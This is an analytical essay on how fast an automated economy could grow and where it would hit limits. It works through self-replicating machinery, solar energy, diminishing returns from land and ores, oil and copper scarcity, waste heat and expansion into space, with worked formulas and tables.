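replication time in seconds = 17.8 million × (mass in kilograms)^(1/4)

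On this line, something that copies itself in a month weighs about half a gram, something that does so in a week weighs about a milligram, roughly as much as a fruit fly, and something that does so in a day weighs less than a microgram. The few large machine designs fit the trend loosely. A NASA proposal from the early 1980s described a 100-tonne factory on the Moon that would copy itself in one year. Freitas and Merkle conclude that self-copying machines a metre or more across would probably take months or years to replicate unless they used molecular-scale manufacturing.

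The exponent of a quarter comes mostly from living things, and it is still unclear whether it applies to machines. The argument about movements at constant speed gives an exponent of one-third. The choice makes only a modest difference to Feynman's machine shop, whose copying time would be eight weeks with an exponent of a quarter and five weeks with one-third. Besides mass, copying time depends on the number of parts and on how much of the work other machines have already done.

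### What nanotechnology could and could not avoid

The logical end of miniaturisation is a machine that builds things molecule by molecule. In their book, Freitas and Merkle consider designs that would copy themselves in about 1,000 seconds. Twenty doublings at that speed would turn one gram of machinery into a tonne in under six hours. They give a figure of two and a half days, which is inconsistent with their own replication time. Nobody has built such a machine, and cells are the only evidence that anything similar can work.

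Even so, it would need energy. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) examined how fast microscopic machines could consume the living world. He estimated that their chemical reactions would need about 100 megajoules per kilogram. If they run on the 40 watts per square metre that Binder's panel delivers, the machinery supported by each square metre of sunlight, including the panel itself, has to stay below a certain weight.

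| Doubling time | Most machinery per square metre of panel |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.5 kg |
| 1 week | 350 g |
| 1 day | 50 g |

Fifty grams per square metre is lighter than ordinary office paper and half the weight of Binder's panel. An economy that doubled every day on solar power would have to be a film, with its mines, factories and computers spread through it. This would change only if production took less energy per kilogram or the power source were more concentrated, not if molecules could be assembled faster.

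Long-distance transport would also take as much energy as before. Binder expects that a nanotechnological economy's energy supply would still take weeks to double if it stored power overnight and sent it across a country, because its batteries would rely on the same chemical bonds and its power lines would have the same electrical resistance. If the economy did everything on the spot, he cannot rule out a doubling time of several days.

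### A month, a week and a day

At a monthly doubling, Binder's 1,000 km system with storage would use about a third of its energy to reproduce itself, before accounting for delays, leaving the rest to build everything else. Energy would therefore not prevent a monthly doubling if the thin panels and light factories work as designed. It is unknown whether the rest of industry could keep up. Its machine tools, chips and robots would all need payback times of six weeks or less, counting everything they depend on. Feynman's machine shop comes close only because it receives its steel and electronics from outside.

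None of the four designs can double in a week once delays are included. The fastest has its factories beside the panels and works only in daylight. Even without delays, doubling weekly would take more than 90 per cent of its energy, leaving almost nothing for the rest of the economy. A design with storage and 1,000 km lines would fall slightly short of weekly doubling even if its factories took no energy to build. Doubling in a week would require either material processes with energy use much closer to the thermodynamic minimum or far lighter factories. In either case, the economy could move very little over long distances.

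Present material processes use too much energy for daily doubling. Even if factories took no energy to build and the system had no storage or power lines, the energy supply would need 1.2 days to double, or 2.3 days including the time to process materials and wait for sunrise. Perfectly efficient processes would cut the 2.3 days to just under one, but only if factories still took no energy to build and no energy went to anything else. No known industrial design comes close to this. The case for doubling in a day rests on bacteria and algae, and on molecular machines that nobody has built.

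## Land, natural resources and diminishing returns

Von Neumann assumed that an economy could always get more land and raw materials, and most of the calculations so far do the same. Machine workers end the shortage of labour, but they cannot make more land, and once they have mined the best ore deposits they have to turn to poorer or deeper ones.

### How much a fixed input slows growth

Let X again be the total stock of machines and machine workers, and let N be an input whose amount never changes, such as land area. A Cobb-Douglas function with both is

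Y = A X^(1−c) N^c

As with capital and labour, the exponent c is also the input's share of income. If people reinvest all output and nothing wears out, the stock grows at the rate

g = Y/X = A (N/X)^c

Each doubling of X therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−c), a fall of about 3 per cent if c is 0.05 and 19 per cent if c is 0.3. The table shows the growth of a stock that doubles monthly at first.

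| Exponent on the fixed input (c) | Doubling time after ten doublings | Time the ten doublings take | Size of the stock after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 month | 10 months | 4,096 |
| 0.05 | 1.4 months | 12 months | 1,050 |
| 0.1 | 2 months | 14 months | 425 |
| 0.3 | 8 months | 34 months | 65 |

Output grows slightly more slowly than the stock, at 1 − c times its rate.

The doubling time changes linearly, as in the accelerating models, but here it rises instead of falling. It grows by about 13 days a year if c is 0.05 and by two and a half months a year if c is 0.3. Growth never stops in this formula. If 5 per cent of the stock wears out each year, growth eventually stops, but even with a c of 0.3 that takes about 25 doublings.

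A fixed input with a small share of income therefore does not stop an economy from starting to double every month, and it only slightly shortens the time the economy could continue doing so. It is also one reason to doubt the AK model's assumption that returns are exactly constant. Hammond criticised this assumption, and Groth and Schou (2002) call it knife-edge.

### How much better technology has to get

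Technology can make up for the fixed input. The growth rate stays constant if A rises in proportion to X^c, so technology has to improve at the rate c × g.

| c | Improvement needed with each doubling | Rate needed for steady monthly doubling | Improvement over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.5% | 0.42 per year | 1.5-fold |
| 0.1 | 7% | 0.83 per year | 2.3-fold |
| 0.3 | 23% | 2.5 per year | 12-fold |

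Each doubling requires the same improvement at any speed, but a faster economy has less time to make it. If c is 0.05, weekly doubling would require a sixfold improvement every year, and daily doubling would require a 300,000-fold improvement.

Whether research could keep up is the subject of a calculation by Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They use the same kind of model as Aghion and colleagues. From Bloom's estimates for the United States, they infer that technology rises in the long run in proportion to the resources devoted to research, raised to the power 0.32. If those resources grow along with the capital stock, output is proportional to

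X^(1−c) × X^0.32

Growth again accelerates if the exponents sum to more than one. This requires the joint exponent on labour and capital, 1 − c, to be above 0.68, so the exponent on fixed inputs, c, must be below 0.32.

The threshold determines whether growth accelerates or slows, but not how quickly. With no fixed input, the growth rate in this model doubles each time the stock has doubled 3.1 times. With a c of 0.05 it takes 3.7 doublings of the stock, and with a c of 0.3 it takes 50. An economy just on the accelerating side of the threshold would barely accelerate before it ran into some other limit. The model also assumes that research keeps pace with the economy. If the economy doubled every month, technology would have to improve about 14-fold a year to match the long-run relationship that Bloom's data suggest.

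Erdil and Besiroglu note that measured returns to scale are well above 0.68 and take this as reasonably good evidence that growth would accelerate for a time after full automation. But an industry that expands today can buy land and materials from the rest of the economy, while the world economy as a whole cannot. The two accept that today's estimates may have little bearing on an economy short of other inputs.

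### When scarcity becomes a ceiling

In the Cobb-Douglas function, enough machinery can always make up for a lack of land. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is below one, it cannot, and output has a ceiling, as it does when essential tasks remain human. When the elasticity is 0.5 and the fixed input starts with 5 per cent of income, the production function becomes

1/Y = 0.95/X + 0.05/N

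Output, the stock and the fixed input all start at 1. However large X becomes, output stays below 20.

| Size of the stock | Output if the elasticity is 1 | Output if the elasticity is 0.5 | Fixed input's share of income if the elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 16 | 14 | 9.1 | 46% |
| 64 | 52 | 15 | 77% |
| 1,024 | 724 | 19.6 | 98% |

The two economies are hard to tell apart for the first doubling or two. After that, the fixed input's share of income rises quickly, and that share determines how much the input slows growth. The small share that landowners and mining companies receive today is therefore a good guide to the next doubling but a poor one to the tenth. The ceiling on output also depends on the elasticity. With the same 5 per cent share, the ceiling is 3.6 times the original output at an elasticity of 0.3 and 8,000 times at 0.75.

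The share could be higher from the start in an economy built to grow fast. Binder's fastest-growing economy devotes 11 times as much of its output to primary metals as the American economy does, and much less to services that need little besides people and offices.

Past data do not settle which case applies. *Natural resources and economic growth* (Groth, 2015) reports that evidence on the elasticity of substitution between capital and energy is inconclusive, and that many ecological economists think it is low. Natural resources' share of income has not risen, although capital and output have grown much faster than resource use. If the elasticity were low, this would be surprising unless people had also become much better at saving resources. They have in some cases, such as electricity generation, where a kilowatt-hour took nearly seven pounds of coal in 1900 and less than one by the 1960s.

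The two explanations differ in how much technology must improve for the economy to double every month. If the elasticity is one, extra machinery supplies most of the growth, and technology has to improve by only a few per cent with each doubling. If it is below one, extra machinery eventually stops raising output, and technology alone then has to double the output from each hectare or tonne every month. Power stations took some sixty years to cut the coal they burned per unit of electricity to a seventh. Once machinery stopped helping, the economy would need an equal saving in every scarce resource in less than three months.

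### Resources that run out

Production uses up oil but not land. In the early 1970s, *The Limits to Growth* warned that the world would run short of resources like oil, and several economists asked what it would take to avoid a decline. In *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources*, Stiglitz (1974) argued that better technology, substituting capital for resources, and returns to scale could offset the shortage.

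The best-known result concerns capital. Suppose output is

Y = Kᵃ Lᵇ Rᶜ

where R is the amount of the resource that people use each year out of a finite stock. Population and technology are constant, and capital does not wear out. If people invest the same amount every year, capital grows in proportion to time, t. Output then stays constant if resource use falls in proportion to

t^(−a/c)

Total resource use over all future years is finite only if a/c is greater than one. Capital can therefore replace the shrinking resource for ever if its exponent, a, is larger than the resource's, c. *Intergenerational equity and exhaustible resources* (Solow, 1973) worked out this case. Groth considers the condition fairly realistic, since capital's share of income is many times that of resources. If a is 0.3 and c is 0.05, each doubling of capital lets resource use fall to 1/64 of its previous level.

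A later result, Hartwick's rule, gives a policy for staying on such a path. Hamilton (1995) describes the policy as investing the income from resources, so that a country builds up machines as it uses up oil.

The result depends on the elasticity being exactly one. If it is above one, an economy can produce without the resource, so exhaustion matters little. If it is below one, each tonne supports only a limited amount of output however much capital is added. A finite stock then yields finite total output, and production must eventually fall towards zero unless technology improves. Even in the favourable case, Groth warns, resource use cannot in practice shrink for ever, because below some minimum the amount of a material is too little to serve its purpose, so in the very long run an economy must do without anything it cannot renew or reuse.

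Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal modelled the discovery of a substitute for an exhaustible resource as a single breakthrough arriving at an unknown date, such as a lasting source of energy that makes fossil fuel unnecessary. Economists call such a substitute a backstop technology. Solar and nuclear power already serve as backstops for electricity, though relying on them slows growth.

These economists were studying how an economy could avoid decline for ever, not how it could grow fast, and in Solow's case capital rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. Depletion makes little difference to the earlier formula when growth is fast. If resource use falls at a rate u, technology has to improve at the rate c × (g + u). With monthly doubling, a c of 0.05 and resource use falling by 10 per cent a year, this is 0.42 per year, the same to two decimal places as without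 depletion.

A rapidly growing economy can also mine more ore each month for as long as the deposits last, rather than rationing it indefinitely. The important factor is therefore how much more each extra tonne costs.

### Poorer ores

In an appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimated for each metal how production costs change as the ore's grade, the percentage of metal it contains, falls. Halving the grade roughly doubles the work of mining and crushing, because the same amount of metal requires twice as much rock. Smelting costs stay the same, because smelters receive concentrate of standard quality whatever the ore's grade.

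Copper is the most serious constraint among the metals industry uses in bulk. Miners dug ore with about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and now dig ore with about 0.5 per cent. Nearly all the copper they ever extracted, some 800 million tonnes, is still in use in buildings and equipment, so doubling the capital stock means mining about that much again.

| Size of the economy | Grade of the poorest copper ore in use | Mining capital per tonne of copper | Mining capital per tonne of iron |
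|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 0.37% | 1.4 times today's | 1.0 times today's |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2.0 times | 1.2 times |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 times | 1.4 times |

The last row is close to a geological barrier. Below a grade of about 0.1 per cent, copper no longer forms grains that a mill can separate. Its atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. The row may already be too optimistic, because a tenfold economy with today's copper content would need 7.2 billion tonnes of new copper, and Binder puts total resources, including undiscovered ones, at five to six billion. An economy that doubled monthly would use those up in about three months.

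There would be good reason to use less copper long before that. Aluminium makes up 8 per cent of the Earth's crust, and an aluminium cable is thicker than a copper cable carrying the same current but weighs half as much. Motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large and heavy as those wound with copper. Steel and aluminium, the main structural metals, face no comparable barrier.

Some rarer metals are harder to replace. At ten times today's output, Binder expects mining capital per tonne to rise fourfold for nickel and sevenfold for iridium and dysprosium. Dysprosium, which helps magnets withstand heat, occurs mixed with other rare earths, so miners would have to process 50 to 100 times as much material as they needed and discard most of it. Motors can use magnets made without rare earths, but these are about a tenth as strong by the usual measure.

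The next table shows how much costlier mining would slow the whole economy. It assumes full automation, emergency-level plant hours and no construction delays.

| Mining capital per unit of output | Growth rate if all mining becomes costlier | Doubling time | Growth rate if only oil and gas do | Growth rate if only copper, nickel, lead and zinc do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.79 | 11 months | 0.79 | 0.79 |
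| 2 times | 0.70 | 12 months | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 5 times | 0.50 | 17 months | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 10 times | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| 20 times | 0.17 | 50 months | 0.23 | 0.75 |

Metals hardly slow growth, because mining them takes little of the economy's capital. Binder estimates that realistic declines in ore grade over the first few doublings would lower the growth rate by about 0.02. The large drops in the table come from oil and gas.

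### Oil, gas and coal

People have burned most of the oil they ever extracted, so growth depends on how much oil it takes to build new capital. Binder estimates that 500 billion barrels, about a third of past oil use, went into making today's buildings and machines.

| Fuel | Extracted so far | Still recoverable | Needed to build a twofold economy | Needed to build a fivefold economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
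| Oil (billion barrels) | 1,572 | 1,500 | 700–1,000 | 2,500–3,500 |
| Natural gas (trillion cubic metres) | 150 | 790 | 75 | 300 |

On these figures, there is enough oil for one more doubling of the present economy, but not for a fivefold expansion. Gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal has no such limit, since more than 10,000 billion tonnes are recoverable and about 400 billion have been used. But burning it on this scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

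A fast-growing economy would therefore have to switch to electricity after a few doublings, and Binder calculated how fast it could grow afterwards. In each row, a single source is assumed to supply all the power.

| Energy supply, at projected 2030 costs | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|
| Today's fossil fuels, without depletion | 0.79 |
| Solar panels without storage | 0.68 |
| Wind | 0.65 |
| Nuclear | 0.50 |
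| Solar panels with four-hour batteries | 0.45 |

Nuclear and solar power limit how much the depletion of oil and gas can slow growth. If oil and gas took ten times as much capital to extract, an economy that relied on them would grow at 0.41 a year, more slowly than one powered by nuclear plants or by solar panels with batteries. The economy would switch before extraction took that much capital, so fuel shortages are unlikely to cause the lowest growth rates in the mining table.

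Switching away from fossil fuels could still cost more than Binder's headline figures allow. He accounts for both poorer ores and the change of energy source by doubling mining's capital needs, which gives a growth rate of 0.70, but his own figures for reliable low-carbon power are 0.45 to 0.50. His 14-month doubling time, which includes construction delays, is therefore optimistic for an economy that has stopped burning fossil fuels, unless its panels and batteries become considerably cheaper.

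### How Britain became less dependent on land

The exponent on a fixed input can also fall, and England is the best-documented case. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates English productivity from 1250 to 1870 using a production function like the one at the start of this section, with land as the fixed input.

The earlier centuries show diminishing returns. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved the population and real wages rose substantially, because each remaining worker had more land. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300.

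After 1760, population, capital and eventually wages all grew quickly. In a competitive market, the rent on land equals the exponent c times output per hectare. If c had stayed constant, rents would have risen in proportion to output, but they rose only modestly. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that c fell rapidly and that its fall explains much of the faster output growth of the Industrial Revolution. Productivity growth in the usual sense also rose, but only from 2 to 5 per cent per decade.

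Coal was probably the cause. In 1560, nearly 90 per cent of energy came from food, animal feed and firewood, which all need land. Coal supplied about half by 1700 and more than 90 per cent by 1850, after steam engines had spread.

| Energy use in England and Wales (petajoules a year) | 1560 | 1700 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 7 | 84 | 409 | 1,689 |
| All other sources | 58 | 85 | 108 | 146 |

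*Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay posted on a discussion forum, compares AI to steam power. According to the essay, industry and cities had been growing since 1600, but land held them back until steam let producers do without it. Labour could now be in the position land was in then. The essay adds that labour's share of income has not yet fallen much in the 2020s, and that nobody has measured how much human labour goes into the whole supply chain behind AI.

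England provides a precedent for growth overcoming a natural resource limit. Land had limited production there for centuries but became a minor resource within a few generations, and growth sped up instead of stopping. But the English case is no guide to how quickly this can happen. Even in the fifty years after 1800, coal use took about 24 years to double. Foreign trade may also have helped to keep rents down, since a country can import food and timber grown on land elsewhere, but the world as a whole cannot.

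### Whether extraction can keep up

Davidson and Hadshar guess in their Forethought note that resources will not hold back an industrial explosion. Shortages have never capped growth, because people used materials more efficiently, found substitutes and got better at mining. In a discussion of the note, Davidson added that societies have spent only a small share of their income on raw materials for at least the past few hundred years, and that this share would have been large if materials had been a serious bottleneck. He accepted that materials may be hard to replace, with an elasticity of substitution below one, but expected that an economy with far more labour and capital would use some of them to extract more materials.

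Ore is better described as a reproducible input with a rising price than as a fixed quantity, N. The effect on growth depends on how steeply the price rises. Suppose minerals take 4 per cent of the capital needed for growth, as Binder estimates, and an economy starts by doubling every month.

| Mining costs follow Binder's estimates for | Doubling time after ten doublings | Doubling time after twenty doublings |
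|---|---|---|
| Iron (1.4 times as high after a tenfold expansion) | 1.1 months | 1.3 months |
| Copper (about 3 times as high after a tenfold expansion) | 2.2 months | 3.5 years |

Both rows extrapolate the estimates far beyond the tenfold expansion that Binder considered, and the copper row leaves out the geological barrier. Still, they show why Davidson could be right about the first several doublings and wrong about later ones, because a cost that rises with every doubling can stay negligible for a long time and then take up most of the economy's output.

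One reader replied to Davidson that people spent most of history at the limit of what their land could feed, and would surely have multiplied faster with endless good land. The English wages before 1600 support this. Land held growth close to zero for centuries, though it did not cap output permanently. The reader also estimated that the world economy has grown by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 in the past 10,000 years. Given that record, it would be surprising to hit a resource limit in the next tenfold expansion, but not particularly surprising to hit one in the next thousandfold. An economy that doubled every month would grow tenfold in just over three months and a thousandfold in ten.

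Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the probability that a new bottleneck, such as a shortage of land or natural resources, will limit faster growth. Growth has become about 30 times faster since the agricultural era, and in that time one new bottleneck appeared, when population stopped rising with income. A simple statistical rule then gives a 40 per cent chance that another will appear before growth becomes ten times faster again. They lowered this to between 10 and 33 per cent, partly because the Earth has much more land and sunlight than people now use. Cutting the doubling time from 15 years to a month would require growth to become 180 times faster, and the same rule gives about a 60 per cent chance that a bottleneck will appear before then. Both the 40 and 60 per cent figures are very uncertain because the rule is based on a single past event.

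They also raise the possibility that some kinds of capital have "intrinsic timescales", as human population does, and cannot grow faster however much people invest. They dismiss this concern for growth of 30 per cent a year, pointing out that China has sustained 10 per cent and briefly reached 15. That comparison is of little use for an economy that doubles every month, which is a continuously compounded growth rate of about 830 per cent a year.

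Opening a mine is likely to take time even with plenty of machines. They have to survey the deposit, remove the rock above it and dig down before they get any ore, and adding more of them helps only until they fill the space at the bottom of the shaft. However much ore was in the ground, a three-month delay in opening a mine would multiply the effective cost of mining capital by eight in an economy that doubled every month. If minerals made up 4 per cent of all capital, the economy would then need 28 per cent more capital in total, which better machines could make up for. With a delay of a year, the cost would rise 4,096-fold and the economy would need about 165 times as much capital.

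Miners could shorten the wait by choosing deposits that need little digging. Lumps of metal-rich rock lie loose on the Pacific floor, four to six kilometres down, where vehicles could suck them up without blasting or drilling. One zone holds about 270 million tonnes of nickel, twice the known reserves on land. It also holds 230 million tonnes of copper, but that is less than a third of what doubling the world's capital stock once would require.

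## How many doublings the Earth and space have room for

An economy that can double in a month may not be able to keep that up for a year. Payback times and construction delays limit how fast it grows, while the supply of energy and materials limits how large it gets. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes these limits by their effect on the growth curve. A maximum growth rate turns accelerating growth into exponential growth, and a maximum size eventually flattens the curve.

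The room for growth is easiest to count in doublings:

number of doublings = log₂ (largest possible size / present size)

Multiplying the number of doublings left by the doubling time gives the time until growth runs out of room. Energy is the most convenient quantity to count, because all production uses it and the supply of sunlight is well known.

### Energy on Earth

People now use energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts (trillion watts). Binder's thin solar panels deliver 40 watts per square metre, so covering all the world's land with them would supply about 6,000 terawatts. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as people use today. The last two rows of the table use sunlight figures from *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb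 and Smith, 2026).

| Energy supply | Terawatts | Doublings from today's use |
|---|---|---|
| Thin panels on all land | 6,000 | 8.4 |
| Thin panels on all land and sea | 20,000 | 10.1 |
| 3,000 times today's use | 54,000 | 11.6 |
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 173,000 | 13.2 |
| The Sun's entire output | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 44 |

If energy use grows as fast as the economy, solar power on Earth could support roughly 8 to 12 doublings. These would take that many months, weeks or days, depending on whether the economy doubles monthly, weekly or daily.

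The upper figure, a 3,000-fold increase in energy use, is generous because it would take about 106 watts from every square metre of the Earth's surface, including the oceans and the poles. Binder's panel delivers about 40 watts per square metre at a sunny site. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a 100-fold increase would need the sunlight on less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts, but that assumes all the sunlight becomes usable energy. At the panel's output, 2 per cent of the oceans would supply 16 times today's energy use, and a 100-fold increase would take about 30 per cent of the world's land.

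Erdil and Besiroglu think physical limits are very unlikely to block explosive growth this century, because the economy is so far from them. That is reasonable for the start of explosive growth. At 30 per cent a year, 8 to 12 doublings take about 20 to 30 years, but at one doubling a month they take a year or less.

Growth would probably slow before it reached the limit, as the best sites filled up. In the simplest model, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the room already in use. An economy that starts by doubling monthly, with all the world's land as its limit, stays within 10 per cent of its original growth rate for about five months and takes almost a year to cover 90 per cent of the land.

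Counting robots gives a much larger number of doublings. Forethought estimates that manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, and that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion of them at 100 watts each, which is 30 doublings. But for most of those doublings, the robots would be a negligible part of the economy. Once they used as much energy as people do today, only about nine doublings would remain.

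The starting size therefore also affects the top speed. If the growth rate doubles with every three doublings of the stock, an economy needs 11 doublings to go from doubling every year to doubling every month. If it started from today's energy use, it would have little or no room left to grow by then. An automated sector that started at a thousandth of that size would have ten more doublings to speed up.

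### Which materials run short first

Binder compared the materials in his solar power system with the world's known reserves, the deposits that miners could profitably work today. The table converts his figures into how much power those reserves could support if no other industry used them.

| Element | Reserves (million tonnes) | Power they could support (terawatts) | Doublings from today's energy use |
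|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | At most 0.19 | 61 | 1.8 |
| Iodine | 6.3 | 69 | 1.9 |
| Tin | 6.0 | 480 | 4.7 |
| Nickel | 140 | 540 | 4.9 |
| Copper | 980 | 1,100 | 5.9 |

Only the panel's light-absorbing layer needs caesium, and Binder thinks caesium-free designs should be possible. Seawater could supply iodine at a higher cost. But an economy that doubled every month would exhaust the reserves of both elements within two months, so engineers would need the caesium-free panels and the seawater plants ready before the rapid growth began.

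Binder expects copper to run short only after panels cover most of the land, but that would require miners to find much more of it. Known resources, including deposits too poor to mine profitably today, total 1,500 million tonnes, enough for panels on 28 per cent of the land. Covering all of it would take about 5,300 million tonnes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites a 2015 estimate that undiscovered deposits hold another 3,500 million tonnes, which would still leave the total slightly short. Aluminium could replace much of the copper.

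The same paper considers extracting copper from ordinary rock instead. It calculates that a very large expansion of conventional solar power would need 20 billion tonnes of copper, and that the continental crust contains 132 trillion tonnes. The amount needed is 0.015 per cent of the total, not 15 per cent as the paper says. The crust therefore contains enough copper, but the difficulty is the energy it takes to extract it from rock that contains so little.

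### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put today's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the atmosphere contribute 2.7 watts per square metre. If waste heat doubled six times, it would contribute about as much as those gases do now.

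Their model balances the heat that the Earth receives against the heat it radiates, which rises with the fourth power of temperature:

new temperature / old temperature = (1 + Q/238)^(1/4)

Q is the added heat in watts per square metre, and 238 is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, in the same units. Temperatures are in kelvin, and the average surface temperature is now 288, or 15°C. The table applies the formula to energy from sources such as fossil fuels, fission and fusion, which release heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel.

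| Warming | Likely effect | Energy use (terawatts) | Doublings from today's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 10,400 | 9.2 |
| 12°C | Large areas too hot for people and many other mammals | 21,500 | 10.2 |
| 42°C | The planet starts to lose its water | 88,000 | 12.3 |
| 85°C | Average surface temperature reaches 100°C | 220,000 | 13.6 |

Balbi and Lingam think such figures underestimate the warming, because a hotter climate would change the atmosphere in ways that could warm it further. In its note, Forethought expects the Earth to become uninhabitable if people produce significantly more energy than the Earth receives from the Sun. By this formula, serious damage begins when they produce about 6 per cent of the solar energy the Earth receives.

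The formula gives the temperature after the Earth has had time to adjust, and the oceans warm slowly. At the level of heating that would eventually warm the Earth by 6°C, the top 50 metres of the ocean would warm by less than half a degree in a month. An economy that doubled monthly could therefore pass the limit before the damage appeared. The delay would be short, though, because each month would add as much heat as all the earlier months together. If none of the heat escaped into space, the surface water would be 6°C warmer within about four months after the economy passed the limit.

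Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that waste heat could bring the Earth's surface to boiling point in 67 years if energy use grew by 15 per cent a year. That is the recent growth rate of AI's power demand, but they apply it to all energy use from the start. AI used only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and they project that it will not match the rest of the world's electricity consumption until around 2050, so their estimate of 67 years is decades too short.

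Two other choices make the limit look too distant. The calculation starts from 255 kelvin, the temperature at which the Earth appears to radiate when seen from space, but ends with a surface temperature of 373 kelvin. Using surface temperatures throughout lowers the count from 14.4 doublings to 13.4. The calculation also sets the limit at the boiling point of water, but *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the estimate, points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable long before its surface got that hot. If the economy doubled every month, these corrections would bring the limit closer by a few months at most.

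The limit also applies to fusion. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the heavy hydrogen in the oceans could fuel about 38 monthly doublings, but the heat would make the planet uninhabitable after fewer than 14.

### Solar power and reflected light

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar and wind power thermodynamically safe because they redirect heat already flowing through the climate. This is partly right, since sunlight that falls on dark ground becomes heat whether or not it passes through a solar panel and an electric motor first. But a panel also adds heat by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected.

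In Balbi and Lingam's model, solar power adds at most 30 per cent as much heat as the same amount of energy from fuel. They reach this figure by assuming that panels turn all the light they absorb into useful energy. Binder's panel turns only a fifth of the sunlight that reaches it into electricity. If it reflects 10 per cent of that light and the bare ground reflected 30 per cent, the panel absorbs an extra fifth of the sunlight, so it adds a watt of heat for every watt of electricity it produces.

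Under these assumptions, panels on all the world's land would warm the Earth by about 3.5°C, the same warming that 6,000 terawatts of newly released energy would cause. Panels on the ocean would add much less heat, because water already reflects little light. People could make other surfaces more reflective to compensate. Solar power therefore allows more growth than fusion only if builders choose their sites carefully or offset the heat.

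### Room in space

The Sun's entire output would allow 44 doublings from today's energy use. That is enough for 3.7 years of monthly doubling, ten months of weekly doubling, or six weeks of daily doubling.

Most of the industry would have to be in space as well, because energy sent to Earth would heat the planet. Cooling is a problem in space too, since machines in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. Zhu and Zhu expect large orbiting data centres to need cooling fins that cover several square kilometres.

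The first factories in space would also be tiny compared with industry on Earth. If they used one gigawatt when energy use on Earth levelled off at 20,000 terawatts, they would need 24 doublings to match it. Even if they doubled every month, total energy use would hardly grow for most of the next two years. To avoid that pause, building in space would have to start long before Earth ran out of room.

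Whether industry could use so much of the Sun's energy is an engineering question that few people have studied. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes an exception, in which Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg combined a 1980s design for a self-copying probe with a procedure for taking planets apart. They argued that humanity could launch a project to settle the entire reachable universe within decades. But Epoch AI complains that researchers rarely estimate how long advanced AI would need to develop such technologies.

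Beyond the solar system, the speed of light rules out sustained exponential growth. Nachtrieb and Smith treat civilisation as an expanding sphere whose energy supply is proportional to its volume. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so if energy use grows at a rate g, the radius must grow at g/3. The edge of the sphere then moves at a speed of

g × radius / 3

The economy's radius cannot grow faster than the speed of light, so it can reach at most 3/g light years before growth has to slow, where g is the continuous annual growth rate. For monthly doubling, that is 0.36 light years. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light years away, and an economy that kept doubling monthly would need enough energy for 51 more doublings by the time its first probe arrived. Other stars can help sustain exponential growth only if the economy doubles no faster than about once a year.

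Even if a civilisation spreads at the speed of light, each doubling of the volume it can reach takes longer than the last. That volume grows with the cube of time, so each doubling takes 26 per cent of the time since expansion began. After ten years the next doubling takes 2.6 years, and after a century it takes 26 years.

### Growth in value without more energy

Economic output measures value, so it could keep growing after energy use and the amount of material in use stopped growing. Better software or a better medicine can be worth more without using more energy, and no known law of physics sets a maximum value per joule.

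Output per unit of energy is rising too slowly to sustain monthly doubling of the economy once energy use stops growing. World energy use grew by 2.1 per cent a year from 1964 to 2024, according to Nachtrieb and Smith. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by about 3.6 per cent a year. The periods differ, but the gap suggests that output per unit of energy rises by roughly 1.5 per cent a year and doubles in about 46 years. For the economy to double monthly on constant energy, this ratio would have to rise 4,096-fold every year, doubling about 550 times as often as it does now.

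Using energy more efficiently would help only briefly. Zhu and Zhu argue that AI could raise output while energy use fell, for example by finding better routes for cargo ships. But even if AI cut the energy needed to make everything by 90 per cent, output could double only 3.3 times before energy use returned to its original level.

Computing has far more room for improvement. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this limit would allow ordinary chips about 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule, compared with 10¹³ today, which is 21 or 22 doublings. Chips that avoid erasing information might do better. Davidson and colleagues also guess that software could become 10¹³ times more efficient (their range is 10⁹ to 10¹⁷), which would add another 43 doublings. At one doubling a month, these gains together would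 last a little over five years.

*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* objects that real computers cannot reach Landauer's limit, and that people respond to greater efficiency by using more energy. But a chip a thousand times less efficient than the limit would still be 3,000 times more efficient than today's, so the first objection leaves plenty of room for improvement. The second does not matter once energy use has reached its ceiling, because efficiency gains can no longer increase it.

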